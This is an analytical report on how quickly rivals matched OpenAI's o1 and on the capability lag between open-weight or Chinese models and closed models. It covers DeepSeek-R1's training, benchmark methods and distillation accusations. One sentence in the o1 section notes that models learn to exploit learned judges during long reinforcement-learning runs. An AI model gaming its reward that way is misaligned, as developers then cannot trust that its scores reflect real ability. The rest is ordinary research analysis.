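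The whole field has also sped up. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Claude 2, released four months after GPT-4, was still 6.5 points behind it. Closing that gap would take about 13 months at the slower rate and less than 6 months at the faster one. A leader in 2026 could therefore be as far ahead in ability as OpenAI was in 2023 and still lose its lead in half the time. Its pull-forward would be smaller when measured in months, even though it had brought just as much ability forward.

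More developers can also afford to compete. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported in June 2026 that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP of compute, the scale that GPT-4 had been the first to reach. Nobody went far beyond that scale for nearly two years, which gave rivals time to catch up. According to Epoch AI, the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. The effect was visible by October 2024, when *OpenAI’s lead over other AI companies has largely vanished* (Kahn, 2024) described the State of AI report, an annual survey of the field. The survey found that models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta had equalled or narrowly beaten GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time.

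If these well-funded rivals are working independently, short lags mean that each release now matters less. But the rivals' funding may be partly a result of earlier releases. A rival whose data centres exist because of ChatGPT still depends on OpenAI's earlier work, even if it doesn't depend on GPT-5. Adding up the small speed-ups from recent models would therefore miss the effect of the investment boom that made those speed-ups small.

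Faster imitation would have nearly the opposite implication, because it shortens the lag without necessarily shortening the pull-forward. The compute estimates for 2024 make it less likely that the first models to match GPT-4 did so through low-compute imitation, since they were all trained with roughly as much compute as GPT-4. We can infer little from these estimates about later models, especially reasoning models, which developers can make by giving an existing model a relatively small amount of further training.

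## OpenAI's o1: rival reasoning models within months

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before answering. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 and the finished o1 that December. Rivals had needed thousands of chips and months-long training runs to match GPT-4, but a developer that already had a good language model only needed to train it further to match o1. The first rival showed a reasoning model within ten weeks of o1-preview's release. Others may already have been close to the idea, or o1 may have been very easy to copy once people knew it existed.

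### Training on checkable answers

By 2022 researchers knew that language models answer better when they work step by step. They prompted models to do this or trained them on worked solutions written by people. Reasoning models instead learn mostly by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning. OpenAI released o1 without a full account of its training, so the best public description comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese rival.

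Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain how they began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text, and set it problems in mathematics, coding and logic. For each problem, the training went like this:

1. The model writes 16 attempts, each with its working followed by an answer.
2. A simple program marks the attempts. It compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs computer code against a set of tests. Attempts also earn marks for laying out the working and the answer correctly.
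3. The program compares each mark with the others: relative score = (mark − average mark) ÷ standard deviation of the marks.
4. The training software adjusts the model so that attempts with positive scores become more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Measured in standard deviations from the average, right attempts score +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. Nobody grades the working, but if checking earlier steps leads to more right answers, the model learns to check more often.

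If all 16 attempts are wrong, they all get the same mark and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the starting model matters a lot. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails all 16 attempts 85% of the time. DeepSeek's base model began with a 15.6% success rate on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, and at that rate all 16 attempts fail only about 7% of the time. The starting model may be why people who tried similar methods two years earlier got much worse results, as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) reports.

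DeepSeek repeated the procedure for 10,400 rounds of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million attempts. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on the AIME (71.0% in the first version of the paper), and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of its 16 answers to each problem. During training, its written reasoning grew steadily longer, and at one point it suddenly began writing "wait" much more often and going back over its steps, though DeepSeek had not given it any examples of this.

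### From ten weeks to eighteen months

OpenAI had been working on reasoning long before o1-preview. News reports in November 2023 described an internal project called Q*, which outsiders date to that summer.

The table gives the main public releases, with each model's ECI score from Epoch AI's data of September 2026.

| Event | Date | Months after o1-preview | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 135.8 |
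| DeepSeek previews R1-Lite | 20 November 2024 | 2.3 | none |
| OpenAI releases the full o1 | 17 December 2024 | 3.2 | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek releases R1 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 | 139.7 |
| Moonshot releases Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 | none |
| Google releases a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 21 January 2025 | 4.3 | 136.2 |
| Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 5.4 | 141.8 |
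| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 6.6 | 144.6 |

xAI's Grok 3, with a score of 139.1, came out in February 2025, though Epoch AI's data date it to 9 April.

The shortest lag is ten weeks, from o1-preview to R1-Lite. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1-Lite was better than o1-preview at mathematics, about as good at coding and worse at other tasks. One early user found R1-Lite as good as o1-preview at high school competition mathematics, but worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story. On the broader ECI, the first rival to pass o1-preview was R1, after 130 days.

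The full o1 was harder to match. R1 came out 34 days later and was about equal to it on many mathematics and reasoning tests. But R1 scored three points lower on the ECI, and the 90% intervals for the two scores do not quite overlap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of o1 after 69 days, well inside the margin of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first rival to score higher, after 104 days.

If the count starts in the summer of 2023 instead, DeepSeek took about 16 months to preview R1-Lite and 18 to release R1. These figures exaggerate OpenAI's lead, because they run from an internal date at OpenAI to DeepSeek's public releases. The ten-week figure probably understates the lead, since OpenAI was still training the full o1 when it released o1-preview.

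The rival releases came close together. DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese company, released their models on the same day, Google followed a day later, and Mercer and colleagues note that a fourth company, iFlytek, had released a reasoning model on 15 January. As with the models that matched GPT-4, this suggests a common trigger, and o1 is the obvious candidate. The January timing has other possible explanations. Mercer and colleagues mention a rush to publish before the Chinese new year and speculation that DeepSeek chose the day of the American president's inauguration. But according to LongPort, Moonshot had already released a mathematical reasoning model, k0-math, in November 2024, the same month as R1-Lite, and neither the holiday nor the inauguration explains those earlier releases.

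### What OpenAI revealed

OpenAI told its rivals that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, and showed that the model was much better than ordinary models at mathematics and coding. It also published charts showing that o1 performed better the longer it worked on a problem, and a few samples of the model's full reasoning.

OpenAI did not disclose o1's size, the problems it trained the model on, how it rewarded answers, or whether o1 used anything besides a single long chain of thought. Users could not see the full chain of thought either.

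This left room for wrong guesses. Many researchers suspected that o1 explored several lines of reasoning at once and chose between them, much as a chess program searches through moves. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models at the research institute Ai2, wrote that people had become obsessed with the charts of thinking time, which a developer can easily produce by adding search to an ordinary model. He thought the more important result was that performance rises with the amount of reinforcement learning, and he complained that researchers had only "potentially misleading blog posts" to go on. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without search. It also avoided using a second neural network to judge the reasoning steps, because models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs.

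Rivals have said little about what they learned from o1. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's 2024 announcement for the idea of using reinforcement learning in this way. Moonshot trained its model first on a small set of long worked examples and then by trial and error, as DeepSeek did with R1. The citation shows that Moonshot knew about OpenAI's work when it wrote the paper, but not whether it had started its own before the announcement.

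Even without details, a demonstration can save a rival a lot of time, because reinforcement learning can take a long time to show its full benefit. R1-Zero was still improving after thousands of rounds of training. Lambert's own group normally stopped after hundreds, and had used only about 50 for its largest forthcoming models. A team that had never heard of o1 could have given up after a few hundred rounds and a modest gain, but seeing o1's results gave it good reason to continue. Lambert concludes that new training recipes seldom protect a company for long, since leaks, or simply the proof that something works, are usually enough for others to reproduce it.

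Some observers made the same argument when R1-Lite appeared. They pointed out that OpenAI had revealed hints as well as proof that the approach worked, and that the samples of o1's reasoning were especially useful. The samples showed what successful reasoning looked like, including the hesitation and backtracking, so rivals could tell whether their own models were on the right track.

### What DeepSeek already had

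DeepSeek did not have to invent much after September 2024. It had introduced its reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, in a paper on mathematical language models early that year. The contributor list in *DeepSeek-R1* credits Junxiao Song with proposing the algorithm and introducing the rule-based marking of mathematics. Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo then showed that marking only the final answer leads a model to produce long chains of reasoning. The paper gives no date for that discovery, although that date matters most for deciding whether DeepSeek needed o1.

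The choice of algorithm was probably not decisive. The supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, reports that the older algorithm PPO, once carefully tuned, did almost as well as GRPO on a mathematics test. PPO dates from 2017, and anybody could have used it.

R1-Zero was good at solving problems but unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese in its working and was weak at general writing. To make R1, DeepSeek went through four more stages:

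| Model | What DeepSeek did | AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning directly on the base model | 77.9% |
| R1-Dev1 | Trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable working | 59.0% |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% |
| R1-Dev3 | Trained on about 800,000 selected examples, three-quarters of them reasoning problems | 78.1% |
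| R1 | Another 1,700 rounds of reinforcement learning, with general requests added near the end | 79.8% |

Lambert describes the reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and the worked examples that prepare a model for it, as larger versions of ideas people had already discussed at length. He thinks the later stages apply familiar techniques in a new way to make the model pleasant to use. Mercer and colleagues also trace many of the techniques through recent papers.

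So DeepSeek had most of the parts before o1-preview came out, but it is much less clear that the company would have put them together on the same scale without o1. Its head start may not have been fully independent of OpenAI, because the paper that introduced GRPO came out a few months after the first reports about Q*. Anyone who believed those reports knew that OpenAI was excited about a way to get language models to do mathematics.

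Part of R1's lag also seems to have come from waiting for a stronger base model. DeepSeek released V3, the finished version of R1's base model, on 26 December 2024, only 25 days before R1. R1-Lite had come out more than a month before V3, so DeepSeek seems to have had a working reasoning method by November and applied it to the stronger model once that was ready. If so, R1's release date depended largely on when DeepSeek finished V3, and o1 can have done little to change that.

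### Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's outputs?

R1's release caused a stock market panic in which Nvidia lost 17% of its value, nearly $600 billion, as investors wondered how many expensive chips AI really needed. Mercer and colleagues quote OpenAI's suggestion on 29 January 2025, nine days after the release, that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". President Trump's adviser on AI said there was substantial evidence of this, but nobody had published any when Mercer and colleagues wrote in early February. OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its rival depended on it, as did DeepSeek in denying it.

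DeepSeek answered the accusation when *Nature*'s referees reviewed its paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the company told them R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders cannot check this directly. There are three places where OpenAI's outputs could have got in:

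- **Web pages in the base model's training data.** DeepSeek concedes that some of these pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have picked up knowledge from them.
- **The last phase of the base model's training.** DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include text generated by OpenAI's models, and that all the data in this phase came from crawling the web.
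- **The worked examples for R1's later stages.** The statement to the referees covers the reasoning examples. It does not obviously cover the examples of ordinary conversation and writing, which DeepSeek took from the data it had used for V3.

R1-Zero provides the best evidence of how much the worked examples mattered, because it scored 77.9% on the AIME without any, while R1 scored 79.8% with them. Even if DeepSeek had taken all of R1's examples from OpenAI, copying could account for only about two percentage points of R1's score on this test. Copying o1's reasoning would also have been difficult because OpenAI hid most of it. Examples taken from OpenAI could have had more effect on R1's conversational style.

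It is harder to rule out that OpenAI's models contributed to DeepSeek's base model, V3. Some researchers doubt that ordinary web text contains enough good reasoning for a model to start checking its own work during reinforcement learning. They suspect that the ability comes from better data late in the base model's training, which could include text from other models. If they are right, DeepSeek may have benefited from OpenAI's models, though mostly from those older than o1. V3 came out only about three and a half months after o1-preview, so most AI-written answers on the web must have come from ChatGPT and similar systems. Any time this saved DeepSeek is spillover from those earlier releases and should not count towards the pull-forward from o1.

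Attempts to repeat DeepSeek's work offer another test. On 25 January 2025, five days after R1's release, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported a small-scale version of R1-Zero. They took an Alibaba model built for mathematics, with 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth of V3's total, and trained it by reinforcement learning on only 8,000 problems. Its score rose from 16.7% to 33.3% on AIME and from 52.4% to 77.2% on MATH, an easier set of problems. Like R1-Zero, the model began to write longer working and reflect on it. The group had probably been working on something similar already, because five days is so short.

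Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, works at Hugging Face, which was trying to recreate R1 itself. He told Scientific American that he could not completely rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's examples, but that other laboratories' attempts suggested its recipe was good enough without them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found DeepSeek's rebuttal as convincing as any publication could make it. The replications are not conclusive, because the Hong Kong group's model scored far below R1 and its base model may also have learned from AI-written text. But they make it unlikely that copying o1's outputs was the main reason R1 appeared so soon. Anthropic later accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation.

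### Why R1 looked so cheap

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1. Its speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added relatively little. Both estimates leave out the compute used for experiments, so the tenfold gap is not evidence that DeepSeek saved compute by imitating o1 and skipping experiments that OpenAI had to run.

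The compute estimates also consist mostly of the base models' training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, or piece of text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about four-fifths of the estimate for R1. The tenfold gap is therefore mainly between V3 and GPT-4o. It may show that DeepSeek was good at training ordinary language models, but it is almost no evidence of how much help the company had with reasoning.

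DeepSeek put the cost of its reasoning training at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. At about two dollars per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek used for V3, that buys about 147,000 chip-hours. A developer with 1,000 such chips could do that much training in about six days. Failed attempts and experiments would add to this, but a large company did not have to wait for a new data centre before trying to match o1.

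### The two-week rumour

Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. It finds this plausible but offers no evidence, and "reproduce" could mean anything from a small experiment to a model as good as o1-preview.

If the rumour is true, Anthropic didn't spend most of its lag discovering the method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out 165 days after o1-preview, so Anthropic would have had a working version for about five months before it released one. It may have spent that time improving the model, testing it, or using it for something else. When R1-Lite appeared, some observers wondered why DeepSeek had shown a reasoning model before Google and Anthropic, which both had more computing power. One suggestion was that Anthropic was using an unreleased reasoning model to produce training data for its ordinary ones.

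Two weeks is also too short to build everything from nothing. Anthropic would have needed a strong base model, a large collection of checkable problems and reinforcement learning software, and must have had most of these already. It might have been about to try the same thing anyway, in which case o1 sped it up by a few weeks. Or it might have had everything it needed for a year without realising how much it could do with it, and could have gone another year without realising if o1 hadn't been released. The rumour is equally consistent with both possibilities, so even if it is true, it is weak evidence of how early o1 was.

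### How early was o1?

In o1's case, the improvement of ordinary language models limits the guesswork about spillover. Those models would eventually have reached o1's overall level even if nobody else had thought of training models to reason. Epoch AI's trend for the best non-reasoning models reaches o1-preview's score in March 2025 and, if extended, the full o1's score in April 2026.

| Model | Lag to the first higher-scoring rival | Time until ordinary models reach the same score |
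|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 4.3 months | about 6 months |
| o1 | 3.4 months | about 16 months |

If o1 did not slow its rivals down, the pull-forward should be somewhere between the two columns. That range is narrow for o1-preview, which was four to six months early, with a spillover of two months at most. The full o1 could have been three to sixteen months early.

The true pull-forward could be longer than the upper figures. Some of the ordinary models in the trend came out after o1-preview, and their developers may have trained them on text from reasoning models. Without that help, ordinary models might have taken longer to reach the same level. The ECI also averages over many abilities, and o1's advantage was much larger in competition mathematics, so the pull-forward there was probably longer than the table suggests.

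For the full o1, the lower half of the range seems more likely. If o1 saved its rivals six months, Cottier's best guess for GPT-3, it was about nine months early. But the experiment that o1 encouraged was far cheaper than training a model like GPT-3 in 2020. A company that already had a model like V3 could test whether long reinforcement learning worked, and the test would cost well under a million dollars. Several companies had such a model by the end of 2024, and some of them would probably have tried it before long. On the other hand, reports about Q* had been circulating for ten months when o1-preview came out, and no rival had yet released a comparable model. Rivals may have needed to see the method work, or their base models may just not have been good enough yet.

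Later reasoning models are less useful for judging o1, because their developers could also learn from R1. DeepSeek published far more about its method than OpenAI had, and let anyone download the model. Sun told Scientific American that almost all work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first rival to pass the full o1, came out ten weeks after R1. Google had its own reasoning model by then, but if it used anything from DeepSeek's paper, the 3.4-month lag depended partly on DeepSeek's decision to publish.

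## Open-weight and Chinese models: the lag measured from 2023 to 2026

DeepSeek let anyone download R1, and most of the leading open-weight models since then have also come from China. Before that, the best ones were usually Meta's. The strongest American models are closed, so people can use them over the internet but can't download them. Epoch AI points out that the lag between open-weight and closed models therefore closely resembles the lag between China and the United States. Several groups have measured one of these lags across dozens of models.

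These measurements are weak evidence of how early any single release was. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Google passed it in 103 days, months before any open-weight model did, so Google's plans matter more than Moonshot's for estimating when a model as good as GPT-5 would have appeared without it. One can also ask how much later everyone else would have reached the same capabilities if the American companies with closed models had never built them. If the followers have been learning from the leaders' models, that delay is longer than the measured lag.

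### Two ways to measure a lag

One method is to plot the best closed score and the best open-weight score to date as two lines over time. The horizontal gap between the lines at a given score is how long open-weight models took to match closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI averaged this gap over all the ECI scores that both lines covered. In May 2026, it instead measured the lag for each day, by taking the best open-weight model available and finding the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

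The threshold method is simpler. It measures the time from when the first closed model reaches a given score to when the first open-weight model does. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks applied this method at every five percentage points on most tests, which produced about 110 lags.

Epoch AI's scores are enough to work one through. Take a threshold of 150 on the ECI:

1. GPT-5 reaches 150.0 on 7 August 2025, which starts the clock.
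2. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), scores 149.94 on 7 April 2026 and just misses.
3. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 on 20 April 2026, which stops the clock after 256 days, or 8.4 months.

At a threshold of 151, GPT-5 no longer qualifies, so the lag starts with Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. It still ends with Kimi K2.6 and is now 5.0 months. Raising the threshold by one point, which is well within the margin of error for any of these models, shortens the measured lag by more than three months. A single threshold is therefore weak evidence, and an average over many is much better.

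The measured lag also depends heavily on what counts as a match. In May 2026, Epoch AI used a rule that was generous to open-weight models. It resampled its benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months under this rule, but would have been six if the open-weight model had needed the higher score outright.

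The threshold method can exaggerate the lag, because the first model to cross a threshold has often scored above its average by luck. Suppose a model would average 48% over many similar tests of 100 questions. It has about a 38% chance of scoring at least 50% on any one of them. If testers try five closed models of this ability, the chance that at least one reaches 50% is 91%, compared with 62% if they try only two equally good open-weight models. Testers do usually try more closed models, so the measured lag tends to start too early.

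A lag can be dated to either its start or its end. The 8.4 months between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.6 could be recorded as the gap in August 2025, which is the forward-looking view of how long open-weight models will take to match the best closed model of the day. Or it could be recorded as the gap in April 2026, which is the backward-looking view of the age of the closed models that open-weight models have just matched.

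The catch-up lag for a particular release runs forward from its release date until another model matches it, so it can't be calculated for the newest models that haven't been matched yet. At the end of May 2026, for example, the best open-weight model was still more than six points short of GPT-5.5, which had come out in April. An average that left out unmatched models would include only the quick catch-ups among recent releases, so the lag would always seem to have shrunk recently. The 17-benchmark analysis and Epoch AI's daily calculation both avoid this problem by looking backward instead.

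### Estimates from three months to ten

Besides Epoch AI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated the lag when it evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro model (CAISI, 2026). Nathan Lambert's *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) and textbook writer Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also give estimates.

| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag in months |
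|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight models, average since January 2023 | 3.5 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI | Around the end of 2025 | Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| Lambert | February 2026 | Open-weight models, overall judgement | about 6 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight models, average for January to May 2026 | 4 |
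| 17-benchmark analysis | 2026 | Open-weight models on public tests | 4 to 6 |
| 17-benchmark analysis | 2026 | Open-weight models on private tests | 8 to 10 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 (93 days) |

The lag may not have grown between Epoch AI's first figure of three months and its next figure of four. Four months is well inside the interval for the earlier estimate, and Epoch AI changed its method between the two.

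Epoch AI's lags of three months for open-weight models and seven for Chinese ones are more surprising, because the two groups overlap so much. One reason for the difference is that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, by Epoch AI's scores, was level with the best closed model from its release in July 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. The open-weight lag was zero for those weeks, while the Chinese lag was not. The other reason is that, for Chinese models, Epoch AI treated two scores as equal only if they were within one point. That is closer to the strict rule, which gives a lag of six months for open-weight models in 2026.

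The gap in points also suggests that four months is too short an estimate of the lag. In the first five months of 2026, open-weight models trailed by eight points on average. Epoch AI measured a gain of 14 points a year for the best models since September 2024, and at that pace eight points take about seven months. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about as much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

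### Public and private tests

Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of tests, and it is largest for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026. The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and its estimate of the lag is nearly the same as the one DeepSeek got from its own choice of tests. CAISI's estimate is very different from both.

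| Tests | Closed models that V4 Pro roughly matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own choice | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
| CAISI's choice | GPT-5 | about 8 |

CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

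p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. It reports ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about three times in four.

V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 did about equally well on published mathematics problems, scoring 97% and 92% on one set. But on PortBench, a test of translating programs into another programming language that CAISI has not released, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a set of abstract puzzles that few outsiders have seen, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%.

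Developers can train a model for the kind of question that appears in a public test, or fail to remove the test's questions from its training data. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do more to raise their scores on public tests than closed ones do, so its own estimate of the lag is probably too low. Lambert makes a similar complaint about public tests and adds that the leading American companies know better which abilities matter. Inflated scores on public tests best explain the 17-benchmark result, in which the lag was nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones.

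Two problems with private tests could also exaggerate the private lag. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies so that the developer never sees the questions, and a badly configured copy scores worse. Some "private" tests have also let developers of closed models see part of the material. But neither problem explains CAISI's result very well, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on chips it rented itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check the set-up. CAISI is not neutral, since it works for a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but it fixed its list of tests before it saw the results.

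Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) again found a longer lag than the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On the index, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. For DeepSeek-V3, however, the index showed a longer lag than the ECI. When V3 came out in December 2024, it was 9.8 months behind on the index, while the first closed models to score higher than it on the ECI were three and a half months old.

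The best estimate of the lag depends on the task. An open-weight model will probably pass a published exam around four months after a closed model does, but eight months is a better guess for unfamiliar work. The lag between companies' internal systems is longer still if closed developers hold back their best models, which Epoch AI notes they sometimes do.

### Has the lag changed?

The 17-benchmark analysis found that the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since, whereas Lambert saw a steady lag of six months. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models at building web pages and other user interfaces. Until then, according to Axios, American officials had been reassured by estimates that the lag was six to twelve months. Interconnects'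 *Kimi K3* describes the model as the closest an open-weight model had come to the leaders since R1.

Raschka's lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor that Moonshot launched in October 2026, is the lowest recent figure in the table. But it comes from one very good model, not an average over many months, and the same calculation gave 177 days for Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo. The lag also depends on which launch date is used. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that customers could use the model on 23 October, but that Moonshot promised the downloadable version only by 4 November. Counting from the downloadable release would lengthen the lag by as much as 12 days.

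The advantage didn't last either. Willison reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index at launch, three points behind the best closed model. Six weeks later it was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), presumably because newer closed models had come out. A follower that releases a strong model twice a year will seem to have caught up twice a year. Averaged over these cycles, and allowing for the differences between tests, the lag has probably stayed somewhere between four and nine months since early 2025. (On cybersecurity, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months.)

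### A tenth of the computing power

A lag this short is surprising given how much less the followers can spend. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two of the main Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined. Epoch AI asks whether inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' outputs could make up for a ten-fold disadvantage. A method that makes everyone's training twice as efficient leaves the gap unchanged, so to close it, a method has to help the followers more than the leaders.

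Epoch AI doubts that the followers are better at inventing. Scarcity does push them to try risky ideas that save computing power, and DeepSeek has produced several good ones. But testing ideas takes chips, and AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments rather than final training runs. Junior researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic also earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Scaling laws, modern large language models and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google.

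Replication helps the followers, but Epoch AI thinks it doesn't help them enough. Staff move between companies in both directions, and the leaders can read the papers that open-weight developers publish. MiniMax and Z.ai also still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't freed them from doing their own research. But this spending is weaker evidence than it looks, because we can't tell from it how many experiments copying saved them. Without the leaders' example, they might have needed twice as many.

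The third route, distillation, looks the most promising to Epoch AI. It has three pieces of evidence:

- DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. To reach the same scores by ordinary training would have taken several times as much computing power on a test of graduate-level science, and hundreds of times as much or more on mathematics problems.
- Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only part of the recipe, so its own contribution was at most six-fold.
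- OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers side by side preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

These results are hard to combine because one is about computing power, one about the amount of text and one about the size of the model. The first also shows how much the saving depends on the subject. The Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on the mathematics test and 62% on the science test, compared with 97% and 72% for R1. The model with 1.5 billion parameters still scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science, because a small model can learn how to solve problems from a larger one but has less room for facts.

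Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not ten-fold, so it would narrow the gap without closing it. DeepSeek V4 Pro is consistent with this. If CAISI is right that it matched GPT-5, it did so with about a seventh of the training compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Distillation can't account for the whole saving, because V4 Pro came out eight months after GPT-5 and everyone's methods had improved in the meantime.

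### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* quotes the details:

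| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic said the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use in long tasks |

Lambert, who wrote the Interconnects article, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would give Moonshot and MiniMax 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, mostly MiniMax's. His own group used about 20 billion tokens of worked examples to train Olmo 3, so he thinks this much data could make a real difference to the later stages of training.

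He considers DeepSeek's share negligible, but by the same arithmetic it comes to between 1.5 and 4 billion tokens, and DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil R1 into the small Qwen models. Those models, though, had far more to learn from R1 than DeepSeek's best model would have had from Claude.

The Chinese columnist She Zongming reports, in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), that a Moonshot manager credited Kimi K3's gains to the company's own innovations in architecture, not to copying existing models. She Zongming lists four of these innovations, including a new way for the network to handle long texts, and argues that nobody could have got them by distillation. That is true, because Claude's answers don't reveal how a network is built. But a company can design its own network and still train it on another model's answers, so the manager's claim doesn't settle what was in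 the training data. DeepSeek had earlier denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples for R1.

Some researchers who accept that distillation happens still think it explains little of the catch-up. They argue mainly that much of the improvement in recent models comes from reinforcement learning, where a rival's answers are a poor substitute for the model's own attempts. Distilled examples help a model get started, but R1-Zero was trained without any. Lambert adds that copying is harder than it sounds, because training on another model's answers sometimes makes a model worse.

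Followers could also replace Claude's answers with answers from human experts. American developers pay experts, often through specialist companies, to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and Chinese companies could hire experts in China to do the same. They probably prefer distillation because it is cheaper and easier. If so, losing access to Claude would raise their costs and slow them somewhat, but not stop them.

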